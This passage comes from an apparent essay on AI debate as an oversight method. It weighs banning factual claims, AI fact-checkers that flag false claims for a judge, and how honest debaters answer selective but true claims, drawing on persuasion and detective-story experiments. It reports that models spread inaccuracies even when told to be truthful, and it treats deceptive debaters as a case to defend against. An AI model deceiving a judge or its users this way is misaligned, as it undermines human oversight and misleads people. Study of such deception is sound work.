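Defenders of a ban can reasonably reply that factual claims are the easiest kind of argument to check, so a debater who wins by stating many facts gives the opponent many chances to catch a false one. An analogy can mislead without containing any statement that someone could look up.

The persuasion experiments offer some support for this. In the 2025 study, two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages, and their accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the AI checker's. An AI checker could therefore check debaters' claims, much as a program checked quotations in the reading-comprehension debates. The messages came from an older version of GPT-4o and were about British politics, which has plenty of sources. Claims at the edge of a scientific field would be harder to look up.

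Corrections also work once somebody makes them, as in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* concludes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, its debates were about subjective questions, and it leaves open whether the pattern will hold for highly capable systems.

An opponent or a program has to check the claims, since listeners couldn't spot the false ones alone. Instructing models to be truthful is not enough either. According to a commentary on the election study quoted in Nature Asia (2025), models spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". An opponent with the same word limit may not have room for every correction. Correcting seven false claims at 20 words each would take 140 words before the opponent made any case of its own. A program that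 marks false claims for the judge would save the honest debater that space and give the deceptive debater less reason to make them.

A fact-checker would not object to the claim about the colonel's pockets, though. To answer a true but selective claim, the honest debater has to know another fact and have room to state it. In many cases this is easy, as with the heel marks. None of these experiments tested how often such an answer is enough, because the persuaders in the political studies had no opponent and the unaltered debaters in the detective study could not respond to the altered speeches.

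The judge must then weigh one true fact against another. An honest debater could help by explaining that large pockets show only that the colonel could have hidden the necklace, while heel marks show where somebody walked. A strict format would forbid this explanation. The detective debates allowed such explanations, but 11 of the 13 judges who reasoned from opportunity still accused the colonel.
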